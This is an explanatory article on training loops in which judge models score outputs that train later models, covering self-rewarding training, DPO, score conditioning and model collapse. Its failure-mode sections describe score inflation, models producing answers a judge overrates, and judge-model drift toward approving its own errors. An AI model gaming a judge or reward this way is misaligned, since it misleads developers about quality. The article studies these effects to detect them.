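# Feedback loops when a judge model's scores train the next model

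## What is the loop, and where does a judge's score enter it?

Developers of AI systems often have one model grade another's output, then use the grades to train a new model. Researchers call the grading model a judge and the number it gives each output a score. A feedback loop arises when the new model, or a judge built from it, grades the material used to train the next model. Most of these models are language models, which learn to continue text, though developers can grade images in the same way.

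Yuan, Pang and colleagues built such a loop around Meta's language model Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model wrote four answers to each prompt. It then graded each answer out of five, following written instructions that gave one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. Because these grades vary between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each answer. They paired the best-scoring answer to each prompt with the worst, dropped the pair if the scores were equal, and trained the next model on 3,964 such pairs. That model wrote and graded the answers for the following round, which produced 6,942 pairs for training its successor.

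A generation is one full round of producing data, scoring it and training the next model on it. In the Llama experiment, the boundaries between generations are obvious. In a long reinforcement-learning run, the model changes a little after every batch of answers, so an observer has to choose the boundaries, usually where the developer saves or releases a model.

Judges come in two main forms. The first, a reward model, is a language model that developers have altered to give a single number instead of text. They usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points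 gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score wouldn't change any prediction. If one reward model gives an average score of 7 and its replacement gives 5, we therefore can't tell from those averages which set of answers is better.

The other form, known as a prompted judge or "LLM-as-a-judge", is an ordinary language model given a grading instruction. It needs no special training, but the wording of the instruction matters a good deal. Yuan and colleagues found that an early version of the Llama model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive five-point instruction, but on only 26.6% with a different five-point instruction.

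### Five ways into the next model

Suppose a judge model scores four answers to one prompt 4.67, 4.00, 3.33 and 2.00. What the next model learns from these answers depends on where the developer uses the scores in training.

| Where the score enters | What the next model trains on | What it keeps or discards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The 4.67 answer | Discards the other three answers, and the score itself |
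| Preference pair | The 4.67 answer as better than the 2.00 answer | Discards the middle two answers and the size of the gap |
| Reward | All four, with pushes of +1.17, +0.50, −0.17 and −1.50 | Keeps every answer; discards the overall level if the method subtracts the average |
| Condition | All four, each with its score written beside it | Keeps low-scored text, with a label |
| Target for the next judge | All four, with the scores as the thing to predict | Keeps every score, including the wrong ones |

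A filter uses the judge's scores to select text for supervised training, which makes the model more likely to produce that text. Lambert describes the usual method, rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and shows that the selection rule matters as well as the judge. In an example with five prompts, taking the best answer to each prompt keeps one from each, while taking the five best answers overall keeps two from one prompt and none from another. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a filter for records of simulated tool use. A judge checks each record against a list of success criteria, and only those that pass go into training.

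Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the Llama experiment used, train on preference pairs. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. Let a be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the better answer, and b the same for the worse one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log σ(β(a − b)), where the constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss doesn't include the judge's scores, so a pair scored 4.67 and 2.00 enters it in the same form as one scored 3.40 and 3.33. The loss falls whenever a − b grows, even if both answers become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the probability of the worse answer falling further.

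Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores directly to update the model. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with a baseline. Kimi K2's training used the average score for the same prompt as the baseline, which produces the pushes in the table. It also added a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The judge then scores new answers from the updated model, so within a single run the model can produce more and more of the answers that the judge overrates.

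With score conditioning, the developer trains on both high-scored and low-scored text, attaches the score or a coarser label to each text, and selects for quality only when the model is in use, by asking for a high score. The model still learns facts and language from the low-scored text, and it also learns which features of text go with each of the judge's labels.

In the remaining route, a judge's scores train the next judge instead of the writer. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) first trained a judge on 4,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 10. That judge scored another 20,000 machine-written answers, and the researchers trained it further on its own scores. It then did better on a test of judges, but it was also being trained to reproduce any systematic error in those 20,000 scores.

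### Who the judge is, and whether it changes

A judge can be the model in training (a self-judge) or another model (a peer judge). Peer judges are common, and according to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now consist of preferences from a leading model that rated the outputs of others. *AudioRSI*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about sound, uses a self-judge. A copy of the model compares each of the model's answers with the others in a group. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and training combines the answer's average with a separate reward for getting the final result right.

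Developers usually freeze a reward model during training because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a fixed judge gives the model a stationary objective. Updating the judge can improve it, but makes scores hard to compare from one round to the next. *Reward Engine* (2026) combines these approaches for agents that use software tools. It tests the judge on counterexamples and repairs it before training, accepts a repair only if the judge still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the judge while it is in use.

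Kimi K2 trains its judge alongside the model. The model ranks its own answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing, against written criteria. Its attempts at tasks with checkable answers are used to keep updating the judge, in the hope that better judgement on those tasks will carry over to requests whose answers nobody can check. The checkable tasks are an anchor, a source of data or judgement that the loop cannot change. Human labels and real-world text can also be anchors.

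### Open and closed loops

A loop is closed when the data or the scores for a generation come from earlier models in the same sequence. Either can close the loop without the other. If a reward model trained on human preferences sorts a fixed collection of human writing once, for one model, the loop is open. If a model repeatedly learns from its own best answers while an outside judge stays frozen, only the data close the loop. If people write every document but each new model supplies the judge that filters or labels the documents for the next, only the scores close it. In self-rewarding training, both the data and the scores come from earlier models in the sequence.

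Real systems are often mixtures. In the Llama experiment, a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and 3,200 human-written examples helped train the starting model. In the *ALMA* recipe, the judge stays the same once it has been trained. Every round starts from the original base model, and the training set still includes the 5,000 human-written examples. But each round also adds 50,000 machine-written answers, so after nine rounds the human examples make up about 1% of the total.

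A feedback loop can form even if the judge is frozen during each training run, because the developer may build the next run's judge from the model it has just trained. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 account of the constitution for its Claude models that Claude produces "rankings of possible responses" that can help train future versions of Claude.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a closed loop differently, as one in which a system creates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. The survey found few loops that meet this standard. Under the definition by origin, a loop can be closed even if people inspect every release, because inspection does not change where the training data and the scores came from.

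### Three failures and the opposing hope

Score inflation is a rise in a judge's scores without a matching rise in quality, as measured by something other than the judge. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that it can happen without an adversary or bad luck. In a small version of its construction, a program should output 1 on each of 20 inputs, but the judge waits only a limited time for each output. The first program gets all 20 right, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes one answer fast and another wrong. The judge would need more time to detect the lost answer, so it counts only the gain and accepts the update. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10 and the number of right answers has fallen from 20 to 10.

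Inflation shows up in data when the judge's score rises over the generations while human ratings or results on unused test questions stay flat or fall. Some scoring methods hide the rise in the judge's score. When a judge only compares answers within a group, as in *AudioRSI*, consistent verdicts always average one half, however good the group is, so inflation is visible only if someone also compares new answers with old ones. Chance also adds to the gap between the judge's score and the other measures, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studied loops that rewrite a model's instructions, therefore recommends reporting a score on items not used in selection. Checking the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 such items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for evaluating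 candidates.

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs, within one model or between models. To detect it within a model, researchers can sample many answers to the same prompt from each model generation and count the distinct ideas, solutions or phrasings. Between models, answers from different developers' systems grow more alike. A quality score alone will not reveal homogenisation, because average quality may rise at the same time. Homogenisation overlaps with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose first rare content and then quality, but collapse can happen without a judge.

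Collusion-like drift is a growing mutual bias between a judge and the models it trains, without any agreement or intent. Shared weights make it plausible because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model and its judge then tend to make the same errors, so the judge approves mistakes it would have made itself. Detecting the drift requires several judges and several families of models. For each judge, researchers can measure how much higher it scores answers from the models it trained than outside judges score the same answers, and check whether that gap grows. A steady gap would be ordinary bias, like the kind Lambert reports for GPT-4, which scores outputs that resemble its own higher. If a judge's scores rise for all models alike, they are inflated but don't show favouritism.

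Training that improves a model's answers may also improve its judging, because judging an answer is a task the model performs by following instructions. Yuan and colleagues wrote that "the model is better able to assign rewards in future iterations" and called this "a kind of virtuous circle". The loop would pass on a decline in the same way, since a slightly worse judge gives its successor worse scores to train on. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, had run only three iterations in one setting, and left open whether models might learn to exploit the judge.

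*RLSR* (2025) offers some indirect support for letting the judge improve. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, practised calculus problems it had made up, while an unchanged copy of the original model graded its solutions. The trained model improved by 8% and then plateaued. The researchers suspected that the unchanged judge had begun to limit progress and proposed updating both models together, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

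## What happens when a score is placed in front of the training text?

In score conditioning, the developer writes each document's score, or a label such as "good" or "bad", in front of the text and trains a model to predict what comes next. A user who later puts the top score in front of a request gets the kind of text that followed that score in training.

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with a chat model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A reward model trained on human preferences scored about 100,000 answers to instructions. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation 1, then wrote each score between the instruction and its answer. The loss for one answer is

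−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prompt, score, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer (a word or part of a word). The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next, whether the answer is good or bad. The score affects only what the model sees before it predicts.

The same study compared conditioning with two other uses of the same scores. Filtering trained the model only on answers with above-average scores. Weighting used all the answers but multiplied each one's loss by exp(score/5), so an answer two standard deviations above the average counted about 2.2 times as much as an answer two below. When GPT-4 graded replies to 160 test prompts, the conditioned model averaged 7.06, the filtered one 6.05 and the weighted one 5.62. The starting model averaged 6.45, so filtering and weighting made it worse by this measure. A standard reinforcement-learning method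 reached 7.02 but needed roughly eleven times the computing power. Human raters also rated it level with conditioning, but they judged how rich, clear and friendly the answers were and did not check whether they were true.

### The one-step rule

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training collection, and P(high | x) the probability that the judge labels it "high". Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the texts that carry the label:

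p(x | high) = p(x) · P(high | x) / P(high)

P(high), the share of all texts labelled "high", is the same for every x, so the rule shortens to p(x | high) ∝ p(x) · P(high | x). A well-trained model asked for "high" should reproduce this distribution. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for feedback written in words. The paper also shows that this distribution best balances earning positive feedback with staying close to the original model, if the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability of getting that feedback.

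Suppose that 60% of the explanations in a collection open with a definition and 40% with an example, and that the judge labels 20% of the first group and 80% of the second as "high". Explanations labeled "high" that open with a definition then make up 12% of the collection, and those that open with an example make up 32%. A request for "high" therefore produces an opening example about 73% of the time, up from 40%. This increase comes entirely from the judge's labels, so it would be just as large if the judge rated examples highly for a bad reason.

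A user can strengthen the effect with guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) gives the formula as p(x) · (p(x | label) / p(x))^γ. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to P(label | x), so guidance raises the second factor to the power γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. With γ at 3, the products in the worked example become 0.0048 and 0.2048, and about 98% of explanations open with an example. Language models apply the formula one token at a time, so it holds only approximately for whole texts.

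### What score labels have added to pretraining

Developers were putting labels in training text before judge models wrote them. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text with "control codes" that gave its source, such as a web address or a section of the discussion site Reddit. Users could then ask for text of that kind. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues brought judgements of quality into pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large text collection. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korbak's team marked each segment of text as good or bad, which reduced undesirable output without spoiling the model's performance on other tasks.

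FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, comes with a judge's scores attached. Llama 3 70B first rated a sample of pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). The collection's makers then fitted a much simpler model, a linear regression, to those ratings and used it to score the rest. They rounded the results and kept only pages with 3 or more. Most of the scores are therefore a small model's predictions of the ratings Llama would have given. Two studies by overlapping groups at the Swiss university EPFL give different figures for the sample. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that Llama rated 450,000 pages, while *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 410,000 were used to train the regression. Some ratings may have been held back for testing, which would explain the difference.

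Both studies trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from this collection. Both put the label in front of 90% of the text and left it blank for the rest, so that the models would also work without one. The earlier study used the rounded scores, which have only three levels, and found no benefit. The later study also tried the unrounded scores to one decimal place. Its results, averaged over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, were as follows.

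| Label in front of the text | Average test score | Tokens needed to match the unlabelled model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6 | No saving |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |

Only the fine scores helped, and the gain in the final test average was small. The researchers averaged three training runs only for the labels that beat the model trained without labels, so the result for coarse scores comes from a single run. In the earlier study, Fan and colleagues asked for the top score by putting "Quality Score: 5" in front of the test questions, which raised the coarse-score model's test result only slightly, from 46.6 to 47.0. Neither study could show whether labelled bad text is worth keeping, because the lowest-scoring pages had already been removed from FineWeb-Edu.

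The fine score may also have helped by indicating a document's topic as well as its quality. Fan and colleagues found that topic was slightly easier to read from the internal activity of models trained with fine rather than coarse labels. If pages on some subjects tend to get 3.4 and pages on others 4.1, the model can use the score to help guess the subject before the text begins.

The later study also moved the label to the end of the text, where the model had to predict it. There, the rounded score did help, raising the average to 47.1 and saving a fifth of the tokens. A model trained this way learns to predict the judge's scores as well as to write, so its developer could use it to label the next collection, which would start to create a feedback loop through the scores.

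Results for images are stronger. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) scored 16 million training images with seven judges, which covered beauty, human preference, the match between picture and caption, and scientific correctness, among other things. They grouped each judge's scores into bins and trained a small image generator (0.36 billion parameters) on the captions together with all seven labels. Users can then set each score separately. The generator reached the final aesthetic score of a model trained without the labels in a nineteenth of the training time. That comparison favours the method, because the user asks for the same score that the researchers then measure. GenEval is a more independent check, which automatically tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. The labels raised the GenEval score from 52 to 57, or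 from 57 to 68 when half the captions were machine-written.

The number of judges also mattered. A version of the generator conditioned only on the aesthetic score scored higher on aesthetics than the seven-label version (6.65 against 6.28), but its GenEval result fell to 33. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preference pairs, labelling each aspect of a picture as a win, a loss or a tie.

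Dufour and colleagues prove that conditioning on scores preserves the variety of the training data, since the model learns from images at every score level. The proof applies to output that mixes all the score levels in the same proportions as the data. Someone who always asks for the top scores gets a narrower range of images.

Castillo and colleagues' own model uses descriptions of content instead of a judge's scores. They used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into recognisable features, and grouped those features into 844 units. For each segment of about 256 tokens, their model receives a list of units that are present and units that are absent. The 3-billion-parameter model followed requests for a given concept more strongly than Pythia 2.8B, a model of similar size, did under four common steering methods. It scored slightly lower on general knowledge (35.0% against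 38.6% on MMLU), which the researchers attribute to repeating their training data almost ten times. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining.

Castillo and colleagues measure how much a label helps by I(Y; F | C), the information that a label F gives about the next passage Y beyond what the preceding text C already gives. If the first paragraph of a page reads like a careful textbook, the label "high" does little to help predict the second. The researchers therefore spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less predictive of what came next and the labels more useful.

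### Repeating the cycle

All these experiments use conditioning once, on a fixed collection of text, so they don't create a feedback loop. A loop forms when a developer asks the model for top-scored text, has a judge score the results and adds them to the next training set.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used a cycle like this to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less offensive. In each round, the model continued a set of prompts with the top label in front, and Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is, scored the continuations. The researchers added these to the continuations from earlier rounds, sorted the whole pool into five equal groups by score, gave each group its own label and trained the model on all five. They also penalised the model for moving away from the original GPT-2.

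When 25 continuations were sampled for each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 3.5%. Human raters who compared the new model with the original GPT-2 found the new model's text less toxic in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Variety, measured as the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

Another comparison supports keeping low-scored text. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best of the five groups, toxicity fell further than when they trained on all five, but variety dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and the text became less fluent. They suspected that the model had learned the small top group too closely.

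Luo and colleagues repeat the step with written comments in place of scores. Their model first learns from answers paired with comments of every kind. In each later round, it is asked for answers that would receive positive comments, gets new comments on what it writes, and trains on the results. In their pilot experiments, this method matched or beat both filtering and reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Under the one-step rule, each round multiplies the distribution by the judge's factor again, so mild preferences can build up over several rounds. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

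*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of repeated conditioning, in robotics. It describes RECAP, a method the company Physical Intelligence uses to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make coffee. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model, the value model, learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. An action that improves the predicted outcome by more than a set margin gets the label "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". The robot's control model trains on both kinds of action and then runs with the positive label in its input. Corrections by human operators always get the positive label.

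The researchers ran two rounds on each of two tasks. The laundry task, folding T-shirts and shorts, used 300 attempts per round and no human corrections, and the number of items folded per hour rose by half. The box task used 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round, and output fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. On the laundry task, conditioning gave much higher output than either weighting the same data by the value model's estimates or using a standard reinforcement-learning method.

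RECAP has two safeguards that many loops between language models lack. People mark which attempts succeed, and the value model trains on those marks, so it cannot drift far from what people count as a folded shirt. In every round, the value model and the policy also restart from their original pretrained versions and train again on all the data collected for the task, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Two rounds are too few to show whether these safeguards would still prevent drift over ten.

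There is little direct evidence about closed loops with score conditioning in language models. Lu's and Luo's experiments repeat the step, but their feedback comes from outside the sequence of models, so only the data pass from one model to the next. Neither tests a loop in which each new model, or a judge built from it, labels the text for its successor. Predictions about that case have to rely on the one-step rule and on experiments that use scores in other ways.

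### How labels stop working

A user can ask for a score that the model has rarely or never seen. Most of the rescaled scores in the 2023 chat experiment lay between −2.5 and 2.5, yet Hu and colleagues requested 5.0 at test time and found that it worked better. The one-step rule can't predict the result when no training text carries the requested label, because P(high | x) and P(high) are both zero. The result depends instead on how the model extends the pattern it has learned. It can do this with written numbers, since 5.0 looks like more of whatever separates 2.0 from 1.0, but it would have no pattern to extend to a special symbol for a level that never occurred in training.

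Combinations of scores can be rare even when each score is common. If seven judges with unrelated scores each sorted images into ten equal bins, one image in ten million would be in the top bin for all seven, or one or two in a collection of 16 million. Real judges' scores are correlated, so the true number is higher, but there are still few training examples with seven top scores. In *MIRO*, lowering the requested aesthetic score to 0.625 of the maximum, with the other six still at the top, raised the GenEval result from 68 to 75. Rarity may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the aesthetic judge often gives higher scores to pictures that don't match parts of the caption, as the aesthetic-only model's results suggest.

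Labels also change their meaning when the judge changes. Suppose one judge gives a 4 only to pages that are clear and accurate, and its more lenient successor gives a 4 to any page that is clear. The label doesn't show which judge assigned it, so a model trained on text from both learns a mixture of the two meanings, and a user who asks for a 4 will sometimes get clear but inaccurate pages. RECAP avoids this problem within each round by relabelling all its data with the latest value model. Re-scoring old text with a single version of the judge would do the same for language models.

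Rescaling can change what a score means even if the judge stays the same. In Hu and colleagues' method, a score of 0 means average for the collection. If a developer rescaled each generation's scores this way, 0 would mean average for that generation, however much better or worse the texts had become.

In a closed loop, labels can also stop being informative. A model that receives requests for "high" produces text that a judge mostly labels "high", and if that text makes up the next training set, nearly every document carries the same label. The most information that a two-way label can carry, in bits, is

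H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the share of texts labelled "high". One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If 38% of the texts are "high", the label can carry at most 0.96 bits per text. If 97% are, it can carry at most 0.19. These are upper limits: a judge that labelled 38% of texts at random would produce labels with 0.96 bits of their own and no information about the texts.

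By the one-step rule, a request for "high" can multiply the probability of any text by at most 1/P(high), because P(high | x) can't exceed 1. When 38% of texts are scored high, that limit is 2.6. At 97% it is 1.03, so the request changes almost nothing. A request for "low" could then still multiply a text's probability by up to 33. *MIRO* uses guidance that steers away from low scores, which could exploit this, but the model would have to learn what "low" means from 3% of the texts.

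When labels saturate, the share of high labels may have risen because the texts improved, because the judge became more lenient, or because the model found features that the judge overrates. The labels alone don't distinguish these causes, so the next model is trained on the same labels in each case.

Labeling text by rank avoids saturation. The labels for Lu and colleagues' five equal groups can always carry up to 2.3 bits, because a fifth of the pool gets the top label however good or bad the pool is. The drawback is that the labels change meaning. As training went on, text written under all five labels became less toxic, so the same label stood for a different level of toxicity in each round. With a fixed threshold, "high" keeps its meaning as long as the judge doesn't change, but the label gives the model less information as more of the text passes.

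## What happens when models train on earlier models' output without a judge?

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, that can occur when models train on earlier models' output. Some of the narrowing in a loop with a judge would have happened without the judge, so model collapse is the baseline for measuring the judge's effect.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) traced collapse to three kinds of error that build up as each model trains on the previous one's output. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite set of examples never matches its source exactly. Second, a model may have the wrong form for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Third, the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model.

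### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one explanation in 1,000 uses a particular analogy, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 explanations for its successor. The chance that none of them uses the analogy is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. If that happens, a successor that copies the frequencies in its training data gives the analogy a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. In practice, a neural network usually gives some probability to things missing from its training data, but the successor still has no examples that show how common the analogy should be.

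Common features drift too. In the earlier collection, 60% of explanations open with a definition and 40% with an example. If the next model trains on a sample of 100, 57 or 63 of them might open with a definition. The generation after that starts from the new figure, and nothing pulls the share back to 60%.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculated how fast this drift happens in a simple model that predicts the next token from observed frequencies. The chance that two randomly drawn outputs differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the number of samples. In the example, that chance starts at 48% and falls to about 18% after 100 generations of 100 samples each. Eventually all the explanations open the same way. The drift has no preferred direction, so if many separate loops started from this collection, 60% would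 end with only definitions and 40% with only examples. In their model, n is the number of examples of one particular context, so the continuations of a rarely seen phrase can lose their variety quickly even in a huge collection.

The same factor appears when the data are numbers and the model is a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. If σ² is the variance, which measures the curve's spread, the usual maximum-likelihood fit gives

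average new σ² = (1 − 1/100) × old σ²

The fit underestimates the spread because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. The curve keeps an average of 99% of its variance each generation, so after 100 generations it keeps an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

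A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance, keeps the variance from shrinking on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a run still shrinks to zero eventually, with probability one. A typical run loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while rare runs gain enough to keep the average constant.

With a million samples instead of 100, the average loss would be one part in a million per generation, too slow to matter. However, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image generators can deteriorate much faster than this calculation suggests. They repeatedly retrained a generator on its own output, starting from as many as 32,768 small photographs, and measured how far each new picture was from the nearest one in its training set. That distance fell almost exponentially over the generations,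 until the models were only copying their training images. The pictures had bunched into many tight clusters, but their overall spread stayed fairly stable, so measuring only that spread could have missed the problem.

### The language-model experiment

A *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues made collapse a prominent question for language models. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on real Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token, so lower is better.

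The researchers then gave the trained model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations became a training set of the same size for the next generation, and the process repeated. When later generations saw none of the original articles, they lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or from 20 to 28. Either way, the models still did much better than the original perplexity of 115. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, the loss was minor.

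The damage is easier to see in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Over the generations, the output became narrower but also gained new errors. The models produced more text that the first model assigned a high probability to, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

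Sampling error may not explain all of this. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a high-probability continuation instead of drawing one at random, so every generation favoured common wording. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of rare cases by chance.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example and in the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet are more likely to accumulate. They trained series of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters), each from scratch, on a collection of children's stories. When new stories replaced the old ones, error on unseen stories from the original collection rose over the generations. When the researchers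 kept all the stories, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers tried a fully synthetic training set that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories evidently mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the original text doesn't have to be human writing to help.

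Accumulation worked less well for one type of image generator trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². The error of the n-th model, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is on average

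replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first model trains on real data, so both factors start at 1. When each new batch replaces the old data, every generation adds new noise at full weight to the noise it inherited. When the batches accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training data, so its effect on the squared error is scaled by 1/i².

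| Generation | Data replaced | Data replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 (π²/6) |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by proving that the contrast holds with probability one in individual runs, as well as on average.

Although the error stays bounded, the tenth model in the accumulating loop has about 55% more error than the first, despite having ten times as much data. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of the first model's.

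### How much real data is enough?

Theoretical results seem to conflict on how much synthetic data developers can safely mix with real data. Seddik and colleagues recommend using much less synthetic data than real data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

In a simplified version of their regression argument, the true rule linking inputs to answers is w, and the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule, w + δ. If a share p of the data is synthetic, a model with unlimited data learns w + pδ, and its squared error is proportional to p²δ². More data with the same mixture can't reduce that error. But when p is 1%, the error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. "Strong" collapse can therefore be very small, and the term describes a limit on improvement,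 not a decline from one generation to the next.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, studied loops in which every generation trains on the original real data and the latest model's output in fixed proportions. If a is the real share and each generation introduces a mismatch of similar size, their limit on the accumulated drift after i generations is proportional to

(1 − (1 − a)ⁱ) / a

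With 10% real data, this factor is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. With 1%, it is 9.6 after ten generations and can approach 100. As the real share goes to zero, the factor approaches i, so the limit grows with every generation. The result also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, meaning that changing one example in the original data changes later models' output little. These conditions are enough to control the error, but a loop that doesn't meet them won't necessarily collapse.

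*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) studies data that accumulate without any record of which examples are real. If the task is to estimate an average and some fresh real data arrive in every round, the mean of all the data eventually reaches the right answer, however small the real share. When at least half the data are real, the variance of the estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. When the synthetic share α is more than half, it falls like 1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾. At 90% synthetic, halving the variance takes about 32 times as many rounds, rather than twice as many. With no fresh real data, the variance rises to 1.64 times its first-round value, so it would be better to ignore everything after the first round.

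Errors in two-class classification can become permanent. The researchers constructed a case with a rare example that is missing from the first round's data about 37% of the time. The first model then has to guess the example's label, and a wrong guess adds wrong labels to the data for later rounds. When most labels are synthetic, the wrong ones may permanently outnumber the right ones. If 60% of the labels are synthetic, a wrong guess has at least a 20% chance of never being corrected.

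Amin and colleagues also show that a different learning method avoids this problem. If a label disagrees with the previous model's answer, it can't have come from that model, so it must be real. The method collects these disagreements to learn where the previous model was wrong. It works with any share of synthetic labels below 100%, but the developer must keep the previous model and know the share. The method also assumes all the real labels are correct.

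### Can one real data point prevent collapse?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of a study published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. Such a model always collapses if it is repeatedly refitted to its own output by maximum likelihood. One outside data point can prevent this, even when the synthetic data outnumber it almost without limit. Tom's Guide covered the study in June 2026 in *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*, which reported that adding a single real data point had prevented collapse "every time".

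The news story leaves out two important details. The loop needs a new outside point in every round of retraining, and preventing collapse doesn't make the model accurate. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q‖θ))

where m is the number of real points per round and D measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one, q. The number of synthetic points doesn't appear in the formula.

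Suppose the data are hourly counts of emails, with a true average of 5. A model trained only on its own samples eventually predicts zero emails forever. With one real count per round, its estimate of the average continues to vary around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, the same as if it were the average of two real counts. With 100 real counts per round, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16.

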